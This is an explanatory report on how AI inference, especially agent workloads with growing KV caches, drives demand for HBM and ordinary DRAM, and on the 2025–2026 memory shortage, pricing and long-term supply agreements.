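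Real systems can fall well short of the bandwidth limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user. The H100 reached 19 to 31 percent of the speed its bandwidth allowed. The L4, a cheaper Nvidia chip with much slower memory, reached 35 to 81 percent. Other delays evidently took up most of the H100's time, so faster memory alone would have helped it less than the formula suggests. These delays probably matter less for larger models, whose weights take longer to read from memory.

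The formula also assumes that each reading of the weights produces one token. In some systems, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which can raise the limit.

### Memory in the newest AI chips

Freed and colleagues note that most leading AI chips use HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor. The table gives the memory capacity and bandwidth of the latest chips. The figures come from Nvidia's and AMD's specifications and, for Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The fourth column is the bandwidth divided by 70 GB of weights, leaving out the cache.

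| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth | Limit for one user, 70 GB of weights | HBM in a full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 274 tokens/s | 20.7 TB (rack of 72 chips) |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 333 tokens/s | 31 TB (rack of 72 chips) |
| Google TPU 8t (mainly training) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 93 tokens/s | About 2,000 TB (9,600 chips) |
| Google TPU 8i (mainly running models) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 123 tokens/s | About 295 TB (1,024 active chips) |

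The total for the TPU 8t comes from Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and the total for the TPU 8i is one chip's capacity multiplied by 1,024. Google's systems fill many racks, so their totals are not comparable with those of Nvidia and AMD. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also announces a TPU 8i Max with twice the bandwidth of the TPU 8i, which would be about 17 TB per second, but lists all the eighth-generation chips as "coming soon".

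In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* gave Rubin's bandwidth as up to 22 TB per second, but Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB per second.

Besides HBM, Nvidia's rack has up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, a type of mobile DRAM, for its 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). A fully equipped rack therefore has about 75 TB of DRAM, the same as 4,700 laptops with 16 GB each, and nearly three quarters of it is LPDDR5X. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center includes 40,000 Rubin chips, 12,000 TB of HBM and up to 30,000 TB of LPDDR5X.

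A model too large for one chip has to be split among several. Each chip reads only its own part of the weights, so their bandwidth adds up as well as their capacity. Dividing the whole Nvidia rack's 1,400 TB per second by 70 GB gives a limit of 20,000 tokens per second for one user, but this leaves out the time the chips take to exchange results. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits on decoding, counts these exchanges among the main bottlenecks, alongside memory bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic.

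Memory inside the processor is faster than HBM, but there is very little of it. Google tripled this memory to 384 MB per chip in the TPU 8i, and Vahdat writes that the company chose the amount with the caches of reasoning models in mind. At 0.33 MB per token, that would hold the cache for only about 1,200 tokens.

### Many users at once

Serving one user at a time would leave most of an expensive chip's computing power unused, so operators process many requests together in a batch. The chip reads the weights once per step and uses them to produce a token for every user in the batch. Singh calculates that, with two bytes per weight, an H100 could serve about 295 users this way before the arithmetic on the weights took longer than reading them.

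Batching does not spread the cost of the cache in the same way. Each user has a different text and therefore a different cache, so every additional user adds to the amount the chip has to store and read:

Memory needed = weights + users × cache per user

In an ordinary model, the chip also reads this much data at each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory bandwidth therefore limits attention during decoding, whatever the batch size.

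Giving each user ten times as much context can cut a chip's total output by about nine tenths. For example, a chip with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 8 TB per second might run a model with 70 GB of weights and the same cache size per token as Llama 3 70B. The weights leave 218 GB for caches, ignoring the working space for calculations. That is enough for 66 users with 10,000 tokens of context each, and the chip can produce at most 28 tokens per second for each of them, or about 1,840 in total. If each user has 100,000 tokens, only 6 users fit, and the total falls to about 180 tokens per second.

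With 32 users on this model, the caches take up more memory than the weights once each user has about 6,700 tokens of context. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) calculates that 100 simultaneous requests to a 70-billion-weight model, each with about 32,000 tokens of context, need roughly 1.1 TB of cache. That is nearly four times the HBM of a Rubin chip.

When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, the system can store the keys and values for that text in the cache once and share them between requests. The rest of each conversation still needs its own space.

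### How agents add to the total

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. After each step, the software adds the model's output and the tool's result to the context and calls the model again. The context grows with every step, even if the user typed only one sentence.

*Lachesis* (2026) found that the longest context in an agent workload was 29 times as long as the longest in a conventional chatbot workload. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, each with a separate context, so one request may need several caches at once.

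Microsoft's records show this growth in commercial use. Arya, Bari and colleagues analyzed more than 121 million model calls from four of the company's workplace services in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026). One service was Deep Research, an agent that searches a company's information to answer questions. They studied 691,000 of its sessions over eight days in June 2026. The software, rather than the user, made 89 percent of the model calls. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the 30th call, which would increase a Llama-type cache from 3.3 GB to 22 GB. The median session ended after 13 calls, but one in a hundred had 160 or more.

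Arya and colleagues estimated that keeping the caches of all live sessions of Microsoft's Deep Research service at their largest size would take 501.8 TB of HBM at the busiest moment, as much as 24 of Nvidia's new racks hold. Microsoft keeps the details of its models confidential, so the estimate assumes 327,680 bytes per token, the figure for Llama 3 70B. With the more compact cache of GLM-5.2, the same sessions would need about 146 TB.

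Most of that memory would be idle at any given moment. The model was working for only 5.6 percent of the time that the caches would stay in memory, because sessions also spend time waiting for tools and users. An operator can delete an idle cache, but the model then has to process the whole context again when the session resumes. In a simulation using Microsoft's records, deleting caches after an hour without use cut the memory required from 501.8 to 140.8 TB, and the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent. But when memory was limited to a tenth of what the busiest hour required, and the least recently used caches were deleted first, 63 percent of calls had to recompute their context.

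Operators can therefore save memory by doing more computation, but only up to a point. More memory would not prevent all the recomputation, because consecutive calls from one session often go to different groups of machines. When the next call to the same model stayed with the same group, the system could reuse 89 percent of the stored context, compared with 29 percent when the call went to another group in the region.

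Instead of deleting a cache, a system can move it to cheaper memory, such as the server's ordinary DRAM or an SSD. *TripleKV* (2026) tested such a system with 20 agents running at once, whose caches totaled 136 GB, about four times the 34 GB of HBM available. On average, up to half of the active agents were waiting for the system to move their caches back into HBM. Ordinary DRAM adds room but supplies data to the processor more slowly than HBM. In Nvidia's new design, the link between each CPU and its two AI chips is rated at 1.8 TB per second, while the HBM on those two chips delivers 38.5 TB per second.

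### Why agents need ordinary servers

The AI chip runs only the language model. When an agent searches a database, opens a web page or tests a program, a CPU usually does the work, using ordinary DRAM. In the logs of Microsoft's coding agent, tool use made up 84.2 percent of events, and the median session included 10 tool calls. A CPU also has to coordinate the steps, prepare data for the AI chips and keep track of each session.

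Data centers are therefore installing more CPUs for each AI chip. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) reported in June that the ratio in systems that run models was moving from one CPU for every eight AI chips toward one for each. Nvidia's new rack has 36 CPUs and 72 AI chips, or one CPU for every two AI chips. Google has doubled the number of CPU hosts in each TPU 8i server, according to Vahdat.

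Using more CPUs per AI chip can add a lot of DRAM. Each CPU in Nvidia's rack can have up to 1.5 TB. At that maximum, one CPU for every eight AI chips provides about 190 GB of CPU memory per AI chip, less than the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin chip. One CPU for every two AI chips provides 750 GB per AI chip, and one CPU for each AI chip provides 1.5 TB. Not every server needs the maximum, but demand for ordinary DRAM could grow much faster than the number of AI chips.

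Estimates of the eventual scale are less certain. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* reports Arm's forecast that data centers will need 120 million CPU cores (the processing units inside a CPU) per gigawatt of power for agents, up from about 30 million in traditional AI data centers. Arm earns money from CPU designs, so it has an interest in a high figure. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center works out to about 18 million cores per gigawatt, so Arm's forecast would require a very large number of separate CPU servers.

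Server sales were already rising quickly in 2026. In January, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicted that shipments of all servers would grow 12.8 percent that year. The firm expected Google and Microsoft to buy more general-purpose servers because people were using AI models more. In July, *General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers* (Tu, 2026) reported that DIGITIMES Research, a Taiwanese firm, forecast growth of more than 19 percent, to nearly 20 million servers, driven mainly by demand for agents.

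By October, TrendForce expected server CPU shipments to rise 31 percent in 2026 and more than 40 percent in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖* (蘇, 2026). Demand exceeded shipments because Intel lacked the manufacturing capacity to fill its orders and AMD's chips competed for scarce capacity at the manufacturer TSMC.

Until late 2025, cloud providers mainly bought HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules for their AI systems. As they added general-purpose servers, they also began buying server modules in a range of smaller capacities, according to TrendForce's findings in I-Connect007. TrendForce attributed the sharp rise in conventional DRAM contract prices in the last quarter of 2025 to these additional orders.

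## How does AI demand make ordinary memory scarce?

The memory in an AI server comes from the same factories as the memory in a laptop or phone, so when data centers order more, less is left for everyone else. HBM reduces that supply further because each bit takes about three times as much silicon as a bit of DDR5. Manufacturers have also sent more of their ordinary DRAM to servers and are ending production of DDR4, which older computers still need.

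### How manufacturers make HBM

DRAM factories build hundreds of identical chips at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut them apart. HBM wafers need several extra steps, which *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes. Machines etch narrow holes into each chip and fill them with metal to form through-silicon vias, vertical connections that carry power and data between the layers of the finished stack. The factory then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the wafer's back until the ends of the vias show, and adds tiny metal bumps to both sides.

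After testing the chips and cutting them apart, the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die, a separate chip that passes data between the stack and the processor. The vertical connections are about 40 micrometers apart, so the bonding machine must place each chip within a few micrometers of its target position. Samsung and Micron heat and press each layer in turn, while SK hynix melts all the joints in one step and fills the gaps with a molding compound.

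The chips also have to be very thin, which makes them bend and break easily. A twelve-chip stack and its base die fit into a height of 720 micrometers, an average of 55 micrometers per layer including the gaps, or about the width of a fine human hair.

After a final test, a packaging company mounts the stack beside the processor on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring. An HBM3E stack has about 1,000 data connections to the processor, and an HBM4 stack has about 2,000, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

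### Why HBM needs more silicon

The vertical connections in an HBM chip take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare an SK hynix DDR4 chip, which stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, with the company's HBM3 chip, which stores 0.16. The HBM3 chip therefore needs 1.85 times the area for the same capacity, even if every chip works.

Stacking adds losses, because one bad joint can ruin a stack of good chips. If each joint succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-chip stacks will be sound (0.99⁸), but only 89 percent of twelve-chip stacks (0.99¹²). Patel and colleagues think defects on the wafer are a bigger problem than stacking, partly because each chip has to pass enough power up to the chips above it.

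Dividing 1.85 by 0.89 gives about 2.1, so wafer defects and other overheads would have to multiply that by about 1.4 to reach three. This estimate is rough because it uses an older pair of chips and an assumed success rate.

Micron put HBM's ratio to DDR5 at three to one in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and said it increases with each generation of HBM. Otto's *Micron* (2026) reports that the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three in May 2026. ServeTheHome reported that Micron gave a figure of about three for HBM3E at the Hot Chips conference that August. The research firm TechInsights gives a range of three to four in *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). These sources give no separate figure for HBM4, but a ratio between three and four would fit all of them.

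If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the 288 GB of HBM on one Nvidia Rubin chip uses as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. At Hot Chips, Micron gave the example of a package with two processor chips and eight HBM4 stacks of twelve DRAM chips each, 96 in total. Memory made up roughly 90 percent of the package's silicon area, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

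### What happens when wafers move to HBM

Suppose a manufacturer makes only conventional DRAM and then moves 10 of every 100 wafers to HBM. Its conventional output falls by 10 percent. At three to one, the ten HBM wafers hold as many bits as 3.3 conventional wafers, so total output falls from 100 to 93.3, or by 6.7 percent. The general formula is:

Fall in total bits = share of wafers moved × (1 − 1 ÷ ratio)

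At a ratio of four to one, the same move would reduce total bits by 7.5 percent. PC and phone makers would lose 10 percent of their supply in either case, because they cannot use the HBM.

Improvements in chip density used to make up for losses of this size easily. According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), density grew about 100-fold in a decade at the industry's fastest, but only doubled over the past decade. Those rates work out to 58 percent and 7 percent a year. If a manufacturer with a fixed number of wafers moved a tenth of them to HBM in one year, its conventional output would still grow by 43 percent at the old pace (1.585 × 0.9), but would shrink by 3.5 percent at the recent pace (1.072 × 0.9).

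Manufacturers have also added equipment, so total output has kept growing. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20 percent more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025 but still fall well short of demand.

Manufacturers first moved wafers to HBM because it was more profitable. Sebastien Naji of the investment bank William Blair writes that HBM brought in more revenue and profit per wafer, at roughly three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM. If a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. At four times the price, a wafer of HBM would bring in only a third more revenue.

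The rise in conventional DRAM prices then ended that advantage. Between June and August 2026, Micron's phone and PC unit had an operating margin of 88 percent, compared with 76 percent for the cloud memory unit, which sells the company's HBM. A year earlier, the phone and PC unit had made 29 percent and the cloud unit 48 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

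Even so, Micron did not move production back to memory for phones and PCs. By December 2025, it had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. On Micron's analyst call in June 2026, its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said the company had made a strategic decision to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of all DRAM. HBM is also becoming more profitable again because Micron has negotiated much higher prices for 2027, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026).

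### More DRAM for servers, less for PCs and phones

When a manufacturer sells DDR5 to a server maker instead of a PC maker, the total supply of memory stays the same, but the PC maker gets less. TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the three largest manufacturers were using their most advanced production lines mainly for HBM and high-end server memory, which left less capacity for PCs, phones and consumer electronics.

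This shift can raise PC memory prices even when PC sales are falling. In March 2026 TrendForce lowered its estimate of PC memory demand but still expected prices to rise, because manufacturers had cut shipments to both PC makers and module makers. PC makers that received less than they had ordered had to pay manufacturers or module makers more for the rest. The largest manufacturers were also gradually leaving the consumer DRAM market.

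Micron's results show the same pattern. From September to November 2025, revenue from its core data center unit, which sells server memory and storage, rose 51 percent on the previous quarter, as both prices and shipments increased. The phone and PC unit's revenue rose 13 percent even though it shipped fewer bits. From June to August 2026, the phone and PC unit was again the only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, despite having the highest margin.

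HBM and ordinary DRAM both matter for the wafers that AI systems use. The HBM in Nvidia's newest rack is little more than a quarter of its memory, but at three to one those 20.7 TB need as many wafers as 62 TB of ordinary DRAM, slightly more than the rack's 54 TB of LPDDR5X. (This assumes that a wafer holds as many bits of LPDDR5X as of DDR5.)

### The end of DDR4

In 2025 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron announced that they would stop making most DDR4. That August, the spot price of a 16Gb DDR4 chip averaged $9.17, 53 percent more than the $5.99 price of a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, even though DDR5 is newer and faster (TechSpot, 2025, which mistakenly gives the capacity as 16GB).

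TechSpot attributes the difference to the manufacturers' move to DDR5 and HBM, not to growing demand for DDR4. Computers designed for DDR4 do not accept DDR5, so their owners could not switch to the cheaper DDR5 without a new motherboard and often a new processor. On September 3, TrendForce reported that the announcements were still pushing DDR4 prices up faster than DDR5 prices, even though spot trading was shrinking.

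Even older memory became more expensive. DDR3 spot prices rose 20 percent in July 2025 and 13 percent in August, or 36 percent over the two months. TechSpot reported panic buying after Samsung stopped making DDR3 and Taiwanese suppliers could provide only limited amounts. LPDDR4X, an older type of mobile memory used in cheaper phones, was also running short as manufacturers cut output and phone brands stocked up.

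The manufacturers still make some DDR4. By September 2025 some had extended production for particular customers, and Micron is investing in a factory in Manassas, Virginia, to supply DDR4 and LPDDR4X to carmakers and industrial companies over the long term.

The DDR4 phase-out explains why old chips became expensive first, but not why DDR5 prices later rose even faster. By September 2026, DDR5's contract price per gigabit was almost as high as DDR4's.

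### Why a small shortfall moves prices so much

A computer does not work without memory, so a manufacturer short of chips will usually pay a much higher price before it stops production. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of −0.2, a 1 percent price rise reduces purchases by only about 0.2 percent.

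If elasticity is the same at every price, the price after a shortfall is:

New price ÷ old price = (1 − shortfall)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The shortfall is the gap between supply and what buyers would want at the old price. If the shortfall is 10 percent and the elasticity is −0.2, the price is multiplied by 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69, a rise of 69 percent. The table gives results for other values. These results illustrate the principle and are not estimates for the DRAM market, where elasticity is constantly debated, according to Patel and colleagues.

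| Shortfall | Price rise at elasticity −0.2 | At −0.5 | At −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 69% | 23% | 11% |
| 20% | 205% | 56% | 25% |

A price elasticity of demand as close to zero as −0.2 is plausible when memory is a small part of a product's cost. Suppose memory makes up 10 percent of a laptop's cost, and laptop sales fall by 2 percent for every 1 percent increase in the laptop's price. A 1 percent rise in memory prices then raises the laptop's price by 0.1 percent, which reduces laptop sales, and therefore demand for memory, by 0.2 percent.

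If memory makes up 30 percent of a device's cost, the same calculation gives an elasticity of −0.6. In January 2026, MS Hwang of Counterpoint predicted that memory would go from under 10 percent to as much as 30 percent of the cost of phones and other devices (Mims 2026, *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All*). So as memory becomes more expensive, further price increases should put off more buyers.

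Stockpiling can turn a small shortfall into a larger one. If every customer tries to add two weeks of stock during a 13-week quarter, orders rise by 15 percent even though nobody is using more memory. During the pandemic, buyers ordered two or three times what they needed, and manufacturers struggled to tell real demand from panic, according to Patel and colleagues.

### How much memory do data centers take?

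TrendForce projected that data centers, both conventional and AI, would take more than 70 percent of the *high-end* memory chips made in 2026, according to an article by Mims in the *Wall Street Journal* of January 16, 2026. The most common estimate of data centers' share, about 70 percent of all memory in 2026, appears to be a misquotation of that article. The article does not define "high-end", but a share of 70 percent is not surprising if the term mainly covers HBM and advanced server memory.

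Other publications then dropped the qualification. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* cites the article but applies the figure to all memory produced worldwide. In March, Tews (2026) wrote in *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* that data centers would use about 70 percent of all memory chips. CSIS's projection of roughly 70 percent of world memory output is probably another version of the same figure.

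TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a much lower estimate from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. The newspaper expected AI to need about 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026, which is 7.5 percent of the global DRAM capacity of 40 exabytes. But it counted each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of standard DRAM, and each gigabyte of GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, as 1.7, which brought AI's share of capacity to nearly 20 percent.

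The estimate is rough because it is based on what AI services are likely to need rather than on sales, and about a quarter of the total is an allowance for spare capacity. It also appears to leave out most of the ordinary DRAM in AI systems and general-purpose servers, so the full share should be higher.

Micron's accounts give a firmer figure, but only for one company. Its two data center units brought in 63 percent of its revenue between June and August 2026, or $34.3 billion of $54.2 billion, according to 박. That revenue includes flash as well as DRAM.

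| Source | Data centers' or AI's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in Mims | More than 70% (2026 projection) | High-end memory chips, all data centers |
| Micron's results, in 박 | 63% (June–August 2026) | Revenue of one company, DRAM and flash, all data centers |
| *Commercial Times*, in TrendForce | Nearly 20% (2026 projection) | DRAM capacity, mainly HBM and GDDR7 for AI |
| *Commercial Times*, in TrendForce | About 7.5% (2026 projection) | DRAM bits, mainly HBM and GDDR7 for AI |

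TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) notes that memory for AI makes up a small part of the units sold but most of the revenue, so shares of revenue and volume can differ widely. Data centers' share of all DRAM bits is therefore probably well above 20 percent and below 70 percent, but these sources do not narrow it further.

### AI and the other causes

Memory ran short in 2025 because demand from data centers grew much faster than manufacturers had expected. Data centers' large share of memory purchases would not have caused a shortage by itself, since manufacturers can plan for a large customer. In September Micron forecast that the number of servers sold would grow by about 10 percent that year, up from its earlier forecast of mid-single digits. By December it expected growth in the high teens, and it said its customers' plans for AI data centers had sharply raised forecasts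 of memory demand.

Some of this demand comes from outside AI. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron also reported a much stronger outlook for traditional servers. Some of these servers run tools for AI agents, while others serve websites and databases or replace aging machines, so the two kinds of demand are hard to separate.

The slump of 2023 contributed to the shortage more slowly, by discouraging investment. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025) reports that the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory early that year, and describes the later shortage as partly a classic reversal of that glut. Manufacturers responded by cutting production, but those cuts cannot have caused the shortage directly, because conditions were back to normal by 2024 and DRAM prices were falling again that autumn. TrendForce's Avril Wu told Mims that the wafers available in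 early 2026 came from investments made three or four years before, when manufacturers had little reason to expand.

DRAM inventories gave buyers some protection at first. According to Contrary Research (2026), they fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to about three weeks in early December, 80 percent less than a year earlier. That implies about 15 weeks of supply in December 2024. The fastest price increases began as this reserve ran out.

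Stockpiling probably made the increase more sudden. In September 2025 TrendForce reported that some American cloud providers planned to start buying for 2026 in the last quarter of 2025. If stockpiling were the only cause, orders would have fallen once the warehouses were full, but contract prices were still rising a year later.

Data center demand, most of it for AI, appears to be the main cause of the general shortage. That demand explains why server memory and DDR5 became scarce along with DDR4, and why PC memory prices rose while PC demand weakened. Weak investment after 2023 and slow growth in chip density made the shortage worse because they kept manufacturers from increasing supply quickly.

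AI's exact share of the price increase can't be isolated, because the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI demand alone would leave supply 20 percent short, and past underinvestment alone would leave it 10 percent short. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.2, AI demand alone would raise prices by 205 percent, and underinvestment alone would raise them by 69 percent. Together, they would leave buyers with 72 percent of what they wanted (0.8 × 0.9) and raise prices by 417 percent. That is 143 percentage points more than the sum of the separate increases, and this extra increase would occur only with both causes present.

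## Who gets memory when there is not enough?

In the autumn of 2025, memory makers rationed their output by withholding price quotes and delivering only part of what customers ordered. A year later, they were reserving much of their future production for customers who had signed contracts of up to five years, often backed by large deposits.

### The halted quotes of 2025

The reports of halted DDR5 orders date from October and November 2025. For the most part, the manufacturers had stopped quoting prices for new contracts, which does not stop deliveries already agreed.

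In early October 2025, Korean and American chipmakers suspended new quotes to business customers for about a week, according to a *Commercial Times* report in TrendForce's *Korea, U.S. DRAM Giants Reportedly Halt Pricing for a Week* (2025). They also cut how long each quote was valid from a full quarter to less than a month. ADATA and Team Group, Taiwan's two largest module makers, stopped quoting too, for the first time since 2017.

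Samsung then postponed its DDR5 contract talks from October to mid-November, and SK hynix and Micron reportedly did the same, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations*. The story came from industry sources quoted in Han's *Samsung delays DDR5 contract pricing to mid-November as spot prices triple*. TrendForce's *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025) gave a slightly milder account, in which Samsung had largely stopped making offers but some other suppliers were still quoting, though they closed very few deals in October. Wccftech made a stronger claim, citing the same halt in pricing as evidence that companies had stopped taking DDR orders altogether.

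A seller has good reason to stop quoting when prices rise quickly. A quote commits the seller to a price, but the buyer can wait until just before it expires to accept. According to SemiMedia, Samsung raised its contract price for a 32GB DDR5 module from $149 in September 2025 to about $239 in November. A buyer with a September quote still valid in November would have saved about $90 per module, or 38 percent, at Samsung's expense. Sellers can reduce this risk by making quotes expire sooner, or remove it by pausing quotes altogether.

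Module makers buy their chips from the manufacturers, so they cannot safely price a module if they do not know what the next batch will cost.

A pause can also push prices up. Industry insiders in TrendForce's October report said it made customers expect further increases, so they ordered early or panic-bought. It also let sellers wait for better terms. PC Gamer relayed a claim that Samsung's delay, together with its warnings about low stock, had raised DDR prices by 25 percent in a week. Prices were already climbing fast, so the pause may not have caused the whole increase.

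Customers who did get a price often received only part of their order. Reports that autumn said manufacturers were delivering about 70 percent of what cloud providers ordered and 30 to 40 percent of what device makers ordered. The gap shows that manufacturers favored cloud providers, but it is a poor measure of how much memory each group lacked, because some customers may have ordered more than they needed.

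### Double ordering

A buyer who needs 100 modules but expects to receive only 70 percent of an order has to ask for 143, or 286 if the buyer expects only 35 percent. Buyers can inflate a single order or place the same order with several suppliers, planning to cancel what they do not need. The industry calls this double ordering.

It makes a shortage look worse than it is, and the effect feeds on itself. Suppose buyers need 100 units and manufacturers can supply 90. In each round, buyers increase their orders to make up for the share they failed to get in the round before:

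| Round | Units needed | Units ordered | Units supplied | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 111 | 90 | 81% |
| 3 | 100 | 123 | 90 | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 137 | 90 | 66% |

By the fourth round, the shortfall appears to be 34 percent, although the real shortfall is still 10 percent. If supply then rises to 100, buyers cancel their excess orders and total orders fall by more than a quarter, even though nobody uses less memory. A manufacturer that built a factory to meet orders of 137 would have far too much capacity.

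Stockpiling is different, because the buyer pays for the chips and keeps them. There is more evidence of stockpiling than of double ordering in this shortage. SemiMedia reported in late 2025 that some customers were buying early and building stocks. SK hynix said on its October 2025 earnings call that customers were placing advance orders even for conventional memory, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. Customers would also do both if they simply needed more memory.

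The same doubt applies to a figure from SK hynix's call of October 28, 2026. The company told analysts that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A request costs the customer nothing, so it is weak evidence that customers would buy that much. Manufacturers learn more about demand when customers have to pay for what they request, which is one reason manufacturers began to insist on long-term agreements.

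### How a long-term agreement works

By the summer of 2026, buyers were competing for chips that factories would not make until the following year. Han (2026) reported in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* that the wait for DRAM deliveries was getting longer. In August, DigiTimes, the Taiwanese technology newspaper that Han writes for, reported that customers had already committed, with prepayments, to buy almost all DRAM and HBM output for 2027, and that the last flash makers were finalizing their contracts.

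Micron has described its agreements in the most detail. On its June 24, 2026 earnings call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*), it said it had signed 16: four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. Most run for five years, from 2026 through 2030, but those with the car industry generally run for three. Together they cover about 20 percent of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its flash.

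The agreements are "take-or-pay", which means the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants the chips. In the largest agreements, the price follows the market between a floor and a ceiling. The price resets every quarter, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. Micron set the ceiling for existing products at their market price in the second quarter of 2026. It has not published the floor, so the table uses an illustrative floor of 50, where the second-quarter price is 100.

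| Market price | Price the customer pays | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | Customer saves 30 |
| 80 | 80 | None |
| 30 | 50 | Micron receives 20 more |

A price floor of about half the mid-2026 level is plausible. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, said on the call that Micron's gross margin had peaked at about 62 percent in earlier booms. He calculated that at that margin, a 64GB server module then selling for $1,500 would sell for about $700, or 47 percent as much. Micron would not discuss specific prices, but its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that margins at the floor would be well above the earlier peaks, so the floor should be higher than Sankar's estimate.

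Micron's revenue figures lead to a similar estimate. The company expected at least $100 billion from 14 of the agreements, or about $22 billion a year until the end of 2030. Mehrotra put the agreements' share of company revenue at about 25 percent. Micron was forecasting revenue of $50 billion a quarter, so that share would be about $50 billion a year. The $22 billion minimum is 44 percent of that. This probably understates the floor price, because the minimum also assumes that customers buy no more than they have to.

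The ceiling soon began to matter. TrendForce's estimates for the third quarter and forecast for the fourth imply that conventional DRAM prices would be 24 to 36 percent above their second-quarter level by the end of 2026. A customer whose price was capped at the second-quarter level would then pay 20 to 26 percent less than the market price. In October, TrendForce said these price ranges were keeping some sellers' increases for server DRAM below the market average (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

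The customer's main risk is a slump. If demand for AI services is lower than expected in 2028, a cloud provider would still have to buy memory it does not need, at prices well above what its competitors pay. The protection against price rises is also incomplete, because Micron will negotiate higher prices for new products such as DDR6.

Micron gives up revenue whenever the market price is above the ceiling, and it expects its costs per bit to rise. It also depends on customers keeping their promises for five years. Because its earlier agreements were easy to renegotiate, Micron now asks customers for security.

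### Deposits and prepayments

Micron expected $22 billion in security under the first 16 agreements, made up of about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are payment guarantees from banks. On the June call, Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, explained that the company keeps the deposits separately and returns them over time, mostly in the second half of the agreement. They are therefore not prepayments, which count toward the price of the chips, although press reports often use that term for such money.

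In the meantime, Micron can spend the deposits as it likes, so they work much like a loan from its customers. Fortune (2026) reported that customers who abandon an agreement lose their deposits. When an analyst asked whether Micron could keep the cash after a cancellation, Murphy did not answer directly and called the deposit a sign of shared commitment.

Micron had received only about half a billion dollars in deposits by June, although Fortune also wrote that it had already collected the full amount. The deposits arrived over the summer, and the company's long-term contract liabilities to customers grew from $0.57 billion to $12.9 billion in the quarter to September 3, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026).

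In July 2026 SK hynix had agreements of up to five years with about ten customers, and some of these agreements also included deposits, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. The company said firm commitments would help it decide when to build factories and buy equipment.

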